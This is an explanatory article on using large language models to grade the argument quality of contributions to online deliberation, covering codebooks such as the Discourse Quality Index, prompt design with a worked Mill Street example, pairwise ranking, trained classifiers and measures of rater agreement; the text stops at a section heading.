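# Large language models as graders of argument quality in online deliberation: validity, cost and human spot-checks

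## Online deliberation and what makes a contribution good

Online deliberation is discussion over the internet in which people exchange reasons about a public question and try to reach a considered judgment together. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four qualities it should have: rationality (people argue for their positions), interactivity (they listen and respond to each other), equality (everyone has the same chance to take part) and civility. Researchers and organisers who want to know how far a real discussion meets such standards often grade each contribution separately, where a contribution is one comment or speaking turn by one participant. Trained human raters used to do this work, following a codebook of written instructions that define each criterion of quality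 and each point on its scale. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can now follow the same instructions and serve as a model grader. Whether it grades well depends on what makes a contribution good, which scholars of deliberation disagree about.

A comment forum is the simplest setting. In the winter of 2020–21, people in Germany discussed the future of public broadcasting on the participation platform #meinfernsehen2021 ("my TV 2021"), and moderators intervened on some of their comments. Dominique Heinbach and Lena Wilms later analysed a sample of 1,682 comments to find out how the moderated ones differed from the rest. Heinbach (2022) summarises the study in *Rationality (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)*.

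*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes Stanford University's platform for small-group video deliberation. Typically 5 to 12 people share a video room, and many rooms can work through the same agenda in parallel. There is no human moderator. Participants watch an instructional video and introduce themselves, then join a visible queue when they want to speak. Software assigns the turns and moves the group to the next topic when a majority agrees or time runs out. It also nudges people to speak, as Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*.

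Some researchers grade contributions to compare events. *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* applied one codebook to both a parliament and a citizens' forum, because there is no agreed standard for how often speakers must give good reasons before a whole debate counts as reasoned. Others want to test a feature of the platform, for instance whether nudges produce better contributions or only more of them. Organisers can also use grades to choose good comments to highlight, and Behrendt and colleagues report that highlighting motivates participants to write better ones. Grading errors matter most in this last use, because random errors largely cancel out in an average over a thousand comments, but a single error can cause a participant's good comment to be overlooked.

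### Two codebooks, one comment

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a widely used codebook for political talk. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* and first tried it on a parliamentary debate. Its categories come from the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences through argument and not under pressure. A rater first looks for a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, and gives no score to a speech without one. That rule suits a parliament better than a forum, where a participant may help everyone by asking a good question. The study of the German platform, by contrast, counted genuine questions towards rationality.

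Suppose a town is discussing whether to close a street to cars, and the shopkeepers object. A participant writes:

> Close Mill Street to cars. If we do, people here will give up driving altogether, and then the whole town will have clean air. The shopkeepers are right to worry about deliveries, so let vans in before ten.

The comment is invented. A DQI rater could plausibly code it like this:

| Criterion | Codes | Mill Street comment |
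|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete link; 3: two or more | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions group interests; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeals to helping the worst off | 0 and 2a |
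| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks; 1: neither negative nor positive; 2: at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | Same codes as for groups | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and degrades them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2: offers one that fits this agenda | 2 |

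These are high marks. The writer links the closure to less driving, and less driving to clean air, which makes a complete inference. The first link is absurd, but this does not lower the code, because raters judge whether the reasoning is complete. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that critics of Habermas want more attention to the substance of arguments, and that the DQI does not code it. A strict reader of the codebook might even give a 3 for justification, counting the exemption for vans as a second demand with its own reason.

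Computational linguists start from the argument itself. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and arranged them in a taxonomy of 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions and eleven narrower ones. The main logical dimension is cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are believable (local acceptability), bear on the conclusion (local relevance) and together give enough support for it (local sufficiency). The main rhetorical dimension is effectiveness, or success in persuading the audience. It includes credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style and arrangement. The main dialectical dimension is reasonableness, which is about resolving the issue. It covers whether the audience accepts the arguments as worth considering and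 the way the author puts them (global acceptability), whether they help people reach a conclusion (global relevance), and whether they rebut the foreseeable objections (global sufficiency).

The Mill Street comment does much worse on the taxonomy's scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Clean air would be a good reason to close the street, so local relevance gets a 3, as does the clear writing. But nobody has grounds to believe that closing one street will end driving in a town. Local acceptability therefore gets a 1, which also lowers local sufficiency, cogency and probably the writer's credibility. The delivery window helps towards a settlement, so global relevance gets at least a 2. Global sufficiency gets a 1 because the comment answers one objection but ignores obvious others, such as the traffic that would move to the next street. A rater could easily defend an overall score of 1.

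A forum that highlighted comments by their DQI codes might put this comment at the top of the page, while one that used cogency would place it far down, and both would be applying their codebooks correctly. Wachsmuth and colleagues chose to leave deliberation out because they see it as primarily about how groups make decisions, through, for example, participation and respect, rather than about the quality of argument.

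Both codebooks have also been hard to apply. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) covered 5,285 arguments. Its pilot raters had trouble telling the taxonomy's narrow dimensions apart, so the project scored only the three main dimensions and overall quality. Work with language models, such as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), is still organized around the same three dimensions.

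Adding the DQI's component scores into one total is hard to justify when the components do not rise and fall together. They did in the British debate on which Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index, where level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups had an average correlation of 0.79, so a sum made sense. The pattern did not hold in later debates. In the handbook *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (2022), edited by Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues, André Bächtiger, Marlène Gerber and Eléonore Fournier-Tombs re-analysed 29 parliamentary debates from Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Sophisticated justification had a correlation of only 0.08 with respect for other people's demands and counterarguments, so politicians who reason at length seem to be about as likely to be disrespectful as anyone else. A single average would therefore give the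 same middling grade to a courteous speaker who offers no reasons and a contemptuous speaker who offers excellent ones.

### Stories and emotion

Suppose another participant in the same forum writes that a van knocked her mother down on Mill Street last winter and that the street should close. A DQI rater would probably give this a 1 for justification, the codebook's "inferior justification" code for a conclusion supported only by an illustration. Many scholars of deliberation think this is a mistake. They worry about inclusion, because a codebook that rewards only formal reasons favours people who already talk that way. Heinbach (2022), in a companion entry on storytelling, describes the alternative, "type II deliberation", in which personal experience, emotion and humour are legitimate and a story can justify a position.

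Some evidence suggests that the two styles are less opposed than this implies. The same chapter in Ercan and colleagues reports that at Europolis, a deliberative forum of European citizens, storytelling was the easiest quality standard to meet, and participants who gave sophisticated justifications also told stories. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a participant who only tells a story still scores low.

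The taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues does include emotional appeal, as a merit if it makes the audience more open to the author's arguments. But including a criterion in a codebook does not guarantee that people can apply it. Their expert raters agreed less on emotional appeal than on any other dimension, and gave most texts the middle score.

Newer codebooks are nonetheless broader. Heinbach and Wilms scored whether a comment contains a personal story and, separately, whether the story supports an argument; their three raters agreed well on both. Tobias Zimmermann's scheme for comments on German local news, which Heinbach also describes, ranks a story that supports a justification above one that serves no demand. Behrendt and colleagues list a score, AQuA, that combines 20 criteria, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) adopts a taxonomy that joins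 argument quality to deliberative quality. Civility is also disputed as a criterion. Goddard (2024) argues in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* that a good dialogue can contain incivility as long as the participants repair the breach. The measures now differ so much in their norms and methods that comparing results across them is difficult, as Bitonti and Gherghina observe in *Conceptualising and measuring deliberative quality*.

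### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same text agree. For the British trial of the DQI, two of the index's designers separately coded 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues. Steenbergen and colleagues report that the two agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. That figure slightly overstates the index's reliability, because three of the nine judgments per speech never varied in this debate. No speaker complained of an interruption, everyone mentioned some group's interests, and nobody offered a compromise. On the other six judgments, the coders agreed 87% of the time, and on level of justification, the criterion closest to argument quality, they agreed 73% of the time.

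Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality the researcher wants to measure. Bächtiger and his co-authors, in Ercan and colleagues, point out that a long, well-reasoned speech in a competitive parliament may serve to promote the party's brand and may not address the other speakers at all. Even if two raters agreed that the speech's justification deserved a 3, that score would be poor evidence of deliberation.

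Agreement on the 15-dimension taxonomy was much weaker than on the DQI. Wachsmuth and colleagues first had seven members of their team rate 20 comments. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They rewrote the guidelines, and three experts then applied their own project's definitions to 320 texts from debate websites. Even for the two experts who agreed most, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

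Some of that disagreement reflects differences in perspective rather than error. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, people with different experiences, personalities and values give conflicting answers about what makes an argument good, and this holds in part even for its logic. Researchers who test a model grader usually average several people's scores and treat the result as the correct answer. Averaging removes some carelessness, but when opinion is divided it also produces a middle score that hides the division.

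*Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* (Gillespie and Goddard, 2023) is the most systematic review of such measures. Gillespie and Goddard collected 67 studies of public, written online discussion and found 123 text indicators of quality, including justification, disagreement and incivility. They judged the indicators' reliability to be middling to low on average. That judgment partly reflects missing information, because they classed an indicator as low if agreement between raters was below 0.50 or if its studies reported no agreement figure. Where studies did report agreement, the mean was a respectable 0.78. Raters may therefore have agreed more than the overall judgment suggests, but this can't be checked for the many indicators with no reported figure.

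The review found low criterion validity, which is the extent to which a score goes together with some outcome outside the text, such as how readers judge the conversation or whether participants change their attitudes. Researchers more often tried to explain an indicator, assuming it already stood for quality, than used it to predict anything. Construct validity, the match between an indicator and the concept it stands for, was high for civility and rationality. A score for justification therefore probably captures something people recognise as justification, but few studies have shown that discussions with higher scores turn out better by any outside measure. This limitation would also apply to a model grader that reproduced the human scores perfectly.

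## Setting up a model to grade contributions

To grade a contribution, a researcher sends a language model a text, called a prompt, that contains the codebook, the contribution and an instruction to return a score. A short program repeats the request for every contribution, changing only the text to grade. The example prompt below grades the Mill Street comment on one criterion of the DQI, level of justification, using the codes of Steenbergen and colleagues in plainer words.

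```
You will grade one comment from an online discussion on one criterion:
level of justification, which is how completely the writer connects
reasons to a demand. A demand is a proposal about what should or should
not happen.
```

Scores
0    = The writer makes a demand but gives no reason.
1    = The writer gives a reason but does not explain its connection to
       the demand, or gives only an illustration.
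2    = The writer gives one complete justification: a reason, and an
       explanation of how the demand would bring it about.
3    = The writer gives at least two complete justifications, for one
       demand or for several.
null = The comment contains no demand.

The grading prompt should tell the model to count an unstated connection only if every participant would clearly understand it, and to treat an exception to a demand as part of that demand. The model should judge whether the reasoning is complete, not whether it is true. It should ignore tone, length, spelling and its own view of the issue, along with any instructions that appear inside the comments.

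Question under discussion: Should the town close Mill Street to cars?

Earlier comment, for context only:
"My shop gets six deliveries a day. Where are the vans supposed to go?"

Comment to grade:
"Close Mill Street to cars. If we do, people here will give up driving
altogether, and then the whole town will have clean air. The shopkeepers
are right to worry about deliveries, so let vans in before ten."

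Return only a JSON object with these fields, in this order:
"demand": the main demand, in a few words
"reasoning": two or three sentences that apply the scale
"score": 0, 1, 2, 3 or null
```

A model that follows these instructions should return something like this:

```
{
  "demand": "Close Mill Street to cars, except vans before ten",
  "reasoning": "The writer connects the closure to less driving and less
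    driving to clean air, which makes one complete justification. The
    delivery window is an exception to the same demand, so it does not
    add a second.",
  "score": 2
}
```

The rule about exceptions settles whether the exemption for vans counts as a second demand, which is unclear in the original DQI. Writing a prompt tends to expose such gaps in a codebook. Human raters need any rule added to fill one, so that they and the model work from the same codebook.

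### How much text to show

The DQI treats each speech, even an interruption, as a separate unit. The obvious equivalent in a forum is the single comment. Stanford researchers likewise had GPT-4 grade single contributions in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*.

A model can also grade larger units. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, graded 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament in segments of up to 1,500 words, using several codebooks, some of them written by a model. Half of the speaking turns in those meetings had ten words or fewer, which leaves little to grade. But a meeting averaged 365 turns and seven segments, so a typical segment contained roughly fifty turns by different people. Researchers can use scores for such segments to tell whether one meeting went better than another, but not which participant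 argued well.

Short contributions are easier to grade if the model also sees what came before. "No, for the reason Anna gave" looks like an unsupported demand until the reader knows what Anna said. The DQI's rule on unstated connections also depends on context, since a rater has to judge what the other participants would have understood. Bosley (2024), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, graded speeches from the US Congress and showed the model up to four preceding speeches, each cut to its first 500 characters so that they would not overwhelm the speech being graded. The model may credit a participant with somebody else's reasons, so the sample prompt labels the earlier comment as context.

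Bosley cut the graded speech too, keeping only the first 3,000 characters, or about 500 words. This is questionable for the DQI, because the second justification that earns a speaker a 3 may come after the cut. Few forum comments are long enough for the cut to matter.

### Writing the scale

A scale needs a range of numbers and a description of each point. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ranges by having twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students' average and the models' average agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between types of task. The models' own scores were least consistent across scales on open-ended tasks where quality is a matter of judgment, such as grading deliberation. The items did not come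 from deliberations, however, and raters could give fractions, so the experiment tested the range of numbers but not the value of describing each point.

The better argument for a 0 to 3 scale is that the human codebook already uses it. If the model grades from 0 to 100, the researcher has to decide which scores correspond to a "2".

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made scores more consistent across rewordings of the prompt, but hardly improved the models' ability to tell good texts from bad ones. A longer codebook therefore won't fix a model that misapplies the criterion.

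Researchers can find such misunderstandings by comparing the model's reasons with people's. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second model looks at the grader's errors and proposes better wording for a criterion. If the grader and a human rater both fail a text but for different reasons, that can also count as an error, because the wording still needs work.

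Anyone who keeps rewording a prompt until the scores match a set of human ratings will overestimate how well it works. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) recorded its criteria before collecting any data, to rule out later tuning. Organisers who want to refine the wording without overestimating its accuracy can adjust it on one batch of human-rated contributions, then test the final version on another.

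### One criterion at a time

Bosley asked for all seven DQI criteria in one request, which is cheaper than seven requests. The drawback is the halo effect, where the judgement on one criterion influences the scores on the others. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared the two methods for models that judge pairs of responses. A model that judged several criteria in one request was more likely to choose the same response on all of them, even though the prompt told it to treat each criterion separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem for single texts, where the verdict on one criterion for the same text changes with the other criteria in the request.

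A model with a strong halo effect could create a false finding in deliberation research. It would give well-argued speeches extra marks for respect, and the researcher would conclude that justification and respect go together even where they are almost unrelated, as in the debates that Bächtiger and his co-authors re-analysed.

Human raters also let their judgement of one criterion influence their scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in twelve models and in human raters on two sets of student essays. On each set, one of the two human raters showed an effect at least as strong as any model's. Human ratings may therefore fail to expose the problem in a model's scores, because they may contain the same error.

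An experiment in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a disadvantage of separate requests. Models judged explanations of why a request had been denied. GPT-6 Luna ranked a good explanation above a bad one 94% of the time when it rated quality right after judging whether acting on the explanation would work, but 89% of the time when it rated quality in a separate request. The earlier question evidently drew attention to something relevant. However, this also means that a score depends on the other questions in the prompt, so scores from before and after somebody adds a criterion are not comparable. Separate requests avoid this problem, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them as its main method because of the halo effect. If a preliminary question helps, the researcher can build it into the criterion, as the sample prompt does by asking for the demand first.

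### The reason and the output

Putting "reasoning" above "score" in the output, as Bosley did, lets the reasoning influence the score. Language models write one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it, so reasoning written after the score can only justify what the model has already given.

How much a written explanation helps depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether verdicts stayed consistent when the explanation was removed. On easy comparisons, most models became less consistent. On hard ones, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly. Many recent models also reason privately before they answer, which probably makes a written explanation less important for accuracy.

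The reason still helps the person who checks the scores, because it shows whether the model misread the delivery window as a second demand. But it may not accurately describe how the model produced the score, so a sensible reason is weak evidence that the score is right.

JSON is a plain-text format with named fields that a program can read reliably. The score field should allow only the values in the codebook, plus a value for when the criterion does not apply. The sample prompt uses null for comments that make no demand. The researcher should leave these comments out of the average, because turning null into 0 would give a participant who asks a useful question the same grade as one who makes a demand and refuses to explain it.

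### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also include contributions that people have already scored. Bosley tested prompts with 0 to 100 randomly chosen example speeches and compared the models' scores with expert codes. Without examples, GPT-4o was off by about 0.67 points on average across the seven criteria, and two cheaper models were off by almost a full point. With 25 examples, the average error of one of the cheaper models, DeepSeek Coder 2, fell to about 0.43, and further examples helped little. But its error on level of justification rose with the number of examples.

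Results were worse in an older study, *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment* (2023), in which Wang, Cheng and colleagues gave models of the GPT-3.5 generation between 3 and 30 scored arguments. Performance fell as the number of examples grew, apparently because the models copied scores from them. Current models are far more capable, but copying is easy to check for. If the examples all have scores of 1 or 3 and the model almost never gives a 2, the examples are probably the cause.

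Examples are most useful where the codebook is ambiguous, such as on the border between an incomplete and a complete justification. The set later used to test the model should not include the contributions used as examples. Evidence conflicts on whether examples help, so it is sensible to try the prompt with and without them on the same human-rated batch and keep the version that does better on the criterion in question, regardless of the average over all criteria.

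### Repeated runs and several models

The same prompt can produce different scores on different runs because a model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 there is almost no randomness, but some models do not let the user change the setting. One of the models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* could run only at 1.

Researchers deal with the variation by combining runs. Wang and colleagues used five, and *CGBench* (2025), a test of scientific reasoning, took a majority vote over twenty. On a short scale the median is a good summary. If five runs give 2, 2, 3, 2 and 0, the 0 pulls the mean down to 1.8, but the median is still 2. With an odd number of runs, the median is also always a score that the codebook defines.

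Repetition reduces only random error. If a model misreads a criterion the same way every time, the median of a hundred runs will be just as wrong as a single run. Scoring a small batch several times is a cheap way to check whether repetition is needed. If the scores hardly change, one run is enough for the rest.

Combining several different models might offset their individual mistakes. Liu (2026) used four models together to code British House of Commons debates in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, and Shizgal and colleagues averaged the scores of several models from different companies. They also treat agreement between models as a sign that a codebook is clear, but accept that agreement does not make the scores valid.

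Averaging the grades of several models helps if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. When Nicolás Benjamín Ocampo, Agnes Paullate Nyiranziza and Davide Ceolin ranked arguments with twelve models in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, the rankings of two of the best, from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, had a correlation of 0.82 with each other but at most 0.48 with the human ranking. The two models mostly differed from people in the same ways, and averaging their rankings would have kept those shared differences. A second model is still useful because contributions on which two models disagree are good candidates for a human to read. It also offers some protection if a provider changes or withdraws the first model.

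### Comparing two contributions at a time

A researcher can show the model two contributions and ask which is better, instead of asking for a score. This helps because people and models may start from different baselines when they give absolute scores. A strict rater and a generous one can disagree about every score and still agree on which of two comments is stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used comparisons for this reason when checking a model's judgments against a person's.

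To turn many comparisons into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each contribution a positive number, its strength g, and assumes that the chance of contribution i beating contribution j is

P(i beats j) = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

If i has strength 3 and j has strength 1, i should win 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 of the time. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same result. Software finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses. Not every pair needs to be compared, because the model can predict the missing results from these strengths. If a third contribution k loses to j two times out of three, its strength is 0.5, and the model predicts that i would beat it 3 / (3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.86 of the time.

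Ocampo and his co-authors applied this method to 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of arguments, judging which was better in logic, in rhetoric and in dialectic. The twelve models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and none was a recent release. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority label counted. Llama-70B with three examples per topic performed best. The table compares it with two baselines that involve no judgment.

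| Method | Same label as the human | Reported kappa | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B with examples | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.477 |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Random answers | 35.8% | 0.29 | −0.01 |

Kappa normally measures agreement beyond chance, so random answers should score about 0. Here they score 0.29, so the reported figures do not follow the usual definition, and 0.493 looks much better than it is. The usual kappa can be estimated from the published shares of each label. On logic, chance would produce about 42% agreement and Llama-70B reached 53%, which gives (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. The other two dimensions give almost the same result. The rank correlation of 0.477 is more encouraging because it is far above the baselines, and combining many weak judgments can produce a fair ranking.

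It is also unclear how well a person would have done, because only one crowd worker judged each pair and agreement between people could not be measured. Part of the gap must come from noise in the human labels.

Ocampo and colleagues report that repeated runs gave different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but this figure counts only pairs that received all three possible labels (A, B and tie) in three runs. Mistral-22B, the model with that figure, gave the same label every time for just 35% of pairs. Llama-70B with examples and several small models gave every pair the same label in all three runs. Such consistency is odd at the temperature of 1 that the researchers used. Starting each run from the same random seed would produce it, so anyone who repeats runs should check that they are independent. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the best model was perfectly consistent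 but chose the human's label barely half the time.

Pairwise grading is also biased by the order in which the contributions appear. Without examples, Mistral-22B chose argument B in about 90% of pairs, while people chose it in 41%. Majority voting over runs in the same order doesn't correct this. *CGBench* addresses it by asking the question in both orders and pooling the answers.

Comparisons suit an organiser who wants to highlight the best comments on a topic, because only the order matters. A researcher who wants to know whether people in one forum justify their demands more often than people in another needs scores, because even the top comment in a ranking may give no reasons. Scoring also takes fewer requests. Scoring 1,271 arguments takes 1,271 requests per criterion, while the comparisons took about nine to twelve times as many, and asking about each pair in both orders would double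 that. Comparisons can be unreliable when two arguments are close in quality. In the 2023 experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 models picked the better argument around three-quarters of the time when the gap was large, but only slightly more than half the time when it was small.

### Classifiers trained on human scores

Before researchers could prompt a model to grade contributions, they took a smaller language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and trained it further on thousands of contributions that people had scored, until it predicted those scores. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30,000 arguments. A RoBERTa model trained on about 21,000 of them reached a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, and an improved version reached 0.56. The best prompted model reached 0.19, but the prompted models were from the GPT-3.5 generation, so the comparison is now mainly of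 historical interest.

A trained classifier still has practical advantages. It is small enough to run on the organiser's own computer, and it stays the same until somebody retrains it. The main drawback is the amount of human scoring it needs. Behrendt and colleagues stress in their survey that such models need high-quality annotated data. A change to the codebook may require scoring thousands of contributions again. With a prompted model, the researcher edits a sentence in the prompt and needs new human scores only to test the result.

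*AQuA*, the best-known classifier for deliberative quality in German comments, merges predictions for 20 indicators, such as justification, sarcasm and storytelling, into one score. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 13,000 comments, mostly from the Facebook pages of German news outlets, that trained coders had scored from 0 to 3 on these indicators. For each indicator they trained an adapter, a small add-on to a BERT model that predicts that one score.

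AQuA weights its indicators according to the opinion of ordinary readers. Experts coded 1,742 comments, and nine crowd workers gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each comment enriched the discussion. An indicator's weight is the correlation between its expert code and the majority verdict. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, 0.395, followed by justification with 0.290. Sarcasm has the most negative, −0.152. To score a comment, AQuA multiplies each predicted indicator score by its weight, adds the results, and rescales the sum so that the lowest possible total becomes 0 and the highest 5.

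Some of the weights rest on almost no data, although letting readers decide what matters is an attractive idea. The third-largest weight, 0.211, is for comments that refer to another user's personal characteristics. This surprised the researchers because, under deliberative theory, comments should engage with people's positions rather than with the people themselves. The small sample may explain the result, since their frequency table shows that only one of the 178 comments checked for this indicator had it. A related indicator, references to the tone or format of another comment, also occurs in one comment out of 178, and its weight is −0.027. The crowd liked the first of these comments and disliked the second, so a single comment determined whether each indicator would raise or lower a score.

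A single score hides such problems. The researchers applied AQuA to transcripts from Europolis, the European citizens' forum. The third-best contribution had the highest possible predicted score for discrimination, which raised its total by 0.07 points because discrimination has a slightly positive weight. The prediction was probably wrong, since the speaker was arguing that Germany should welcome immigrants, but somebody who saw only the total of 3.97 would have had no reason to check it.

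The three lowest totals all went to questions or invitations to speak. One participant asked what the group was discussing and whether it was talking about quotas, and received 1.00. That is a quarter of a point below the 1.25 that AQuA's formula gives a comment in which the adapters detect nothing.

The adapters also differ in accuracy. Their average F1 score is 0.78 (1 is perfect), but the relevance adapter, which has the fourth-largest weight, scores only 0.37. An organiser can allow for this because AQuA produces 20 separate predictions before adding them up. Keeping them next to the total shows whether a low score came from sarcasm or from a question.

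## Measuring agreement between model and human raters

To test a model grader, a researcher asks people to score a sample of the same contributions with the same codebook, then compares their scores with the model's. Because people will disagree with each other, the researcher first has to decide which human benchmark to use. The choice of statistic matters just as much, because the same scores can show high agreement on one standard measure and low agreement on another.

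### The reference rating

A reference rating is usually the average of several people's scores for one contribution. If Ruth, Sam and Tariq score the Mill Street comment 3, 1 and 1 for level of justification, its reference rating is 1.67.

A figure for how closely the model matches the reference rating means little without a comparable figure for human raters. Comparing Ruth with the reference rating overstates how closely she agrees with the other raters, because her own 3 is part of the 1.67. She is 1.33 points from the average of all three raters but 2 points from the average of Sam and Tariq. With three raters, including a person's own score always cuts that person's distance from the average by a third. It also inflates correlations. If all three people scored at random, each would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of the three.

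A fair way to compare the model with three human raters, Ruth, Sam and Tariq, is to leave out one rater at a time. The researcher averages Sam's and Tariq's scores, then measures how closely Ruth and the model each match that average. Repeating this with Sam left out, and then Tariq, gives three human figures and three model figures to compare. Stanford researchers used a similar comparison to test GPT-4 against eight human raters. The model and the omitted rater must be compared with the same two-person average, because an average of all three raters would contain less noise and be easier for the model to match.

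### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of contributions to which two raters give the same score. It does not show how many of those matches are due to chance. For example, two people who choose between two codes by tossing a coin will match about half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, then

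kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each code. If one rater gives a 2 to 60% of comments and the other to 50%, they would both give a 2 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comments by chance, and p_e is the sum of these products over all the codes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Basic kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as being as bad as a 0 against a 3, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller differences. With linear weights on a scale from 0 to 3, a difference of one point counts as two-thirds of a match and a difference of two points as one-third.

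Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same contribution, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data set. Alpha measures how well a group of raters can tell the contributions apart. It is 0 if two ratings of the same contribution differ, on average, as much as any two ratings in the data set. On a numerical scale, the researcher can square the differences, so that a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits projects where each volunteer scores only part of the material.

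Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. Its reasoning is that raters guess only on the contributions they find hard, so heavy use of one code is not in itself a sign of guessing. If there are K codes and π_k is the average share of contributions that the two raters assign to code k, then

p_e = [sum of π_k × (1 − π_k)] / (K − 1)

When nearly every contribution gets the same code, AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls towards 0, while kappa's rises towards 1. AC1 estimates how often two raters agree, excluding cases where their codes match because of guesses on hard contributions.

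Rank correlation measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the contributions. Spearman's version replaces the scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of pairs of contributions that the raters order the same way minus the share they order differently. Suppose people give a third of the comments a 0, a third a 1 and a third a 2, and a model gives every comment one point more. The rank correlation is 1, percent agreement is 0, and kappa is −0.29. The model could be used to highlight the best comments but not to count those that give no reason, because it never gives a 0.

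### When most contributions get the same score

Many criteria of deliberative quality have one dominant code. Most speakers neither praise nor insult a social group, for example, so a rater will call most speeches neutral. Suppose two raters each call 90 out of 100 speeches neutral, and agree on 84:

| | Second rater: neutral | Second rater: not neutral |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: neutral | 82 | 8 |
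| First rater: not neutral | 8 | 2 |

Chance agreement for kappa is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Chance agreement for AC1 is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which gives an AC1 of (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. Most researchers would consider the AC1 value a success but the kappa value a failure.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many see it as a reason to prefer AC1, but the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which speeches are not neutral. Each rater marked ten speeches as not neutral, but they had only two in common, and chance alone would have produced one. The ratings are good enough to show that most speeches are neutral, but almost useless for finding the speeches that insult or praise a group.

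It helps to add a third rater who calls every speech neutral without reading it. The table compares this rater with the first.

| Statistic | The two raters who read the speeches | The first rater and the one who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation | 0.11 | Undefined, because one rater's scores never vary |

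AC1 is higher for the rater who read nothing, so a high AC1 on a skewed criterion is weak evidence that a model can apply that criterion. Kappa's weakness is that it depends on very few speeches. If the two careful raters had shared four of their ten unusual speeches instead of two, kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Publishing the full table of codes, as above, lets readers see both problems and takes less space than defending one statistic over the other.

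### A test on speeches in the House of Commons

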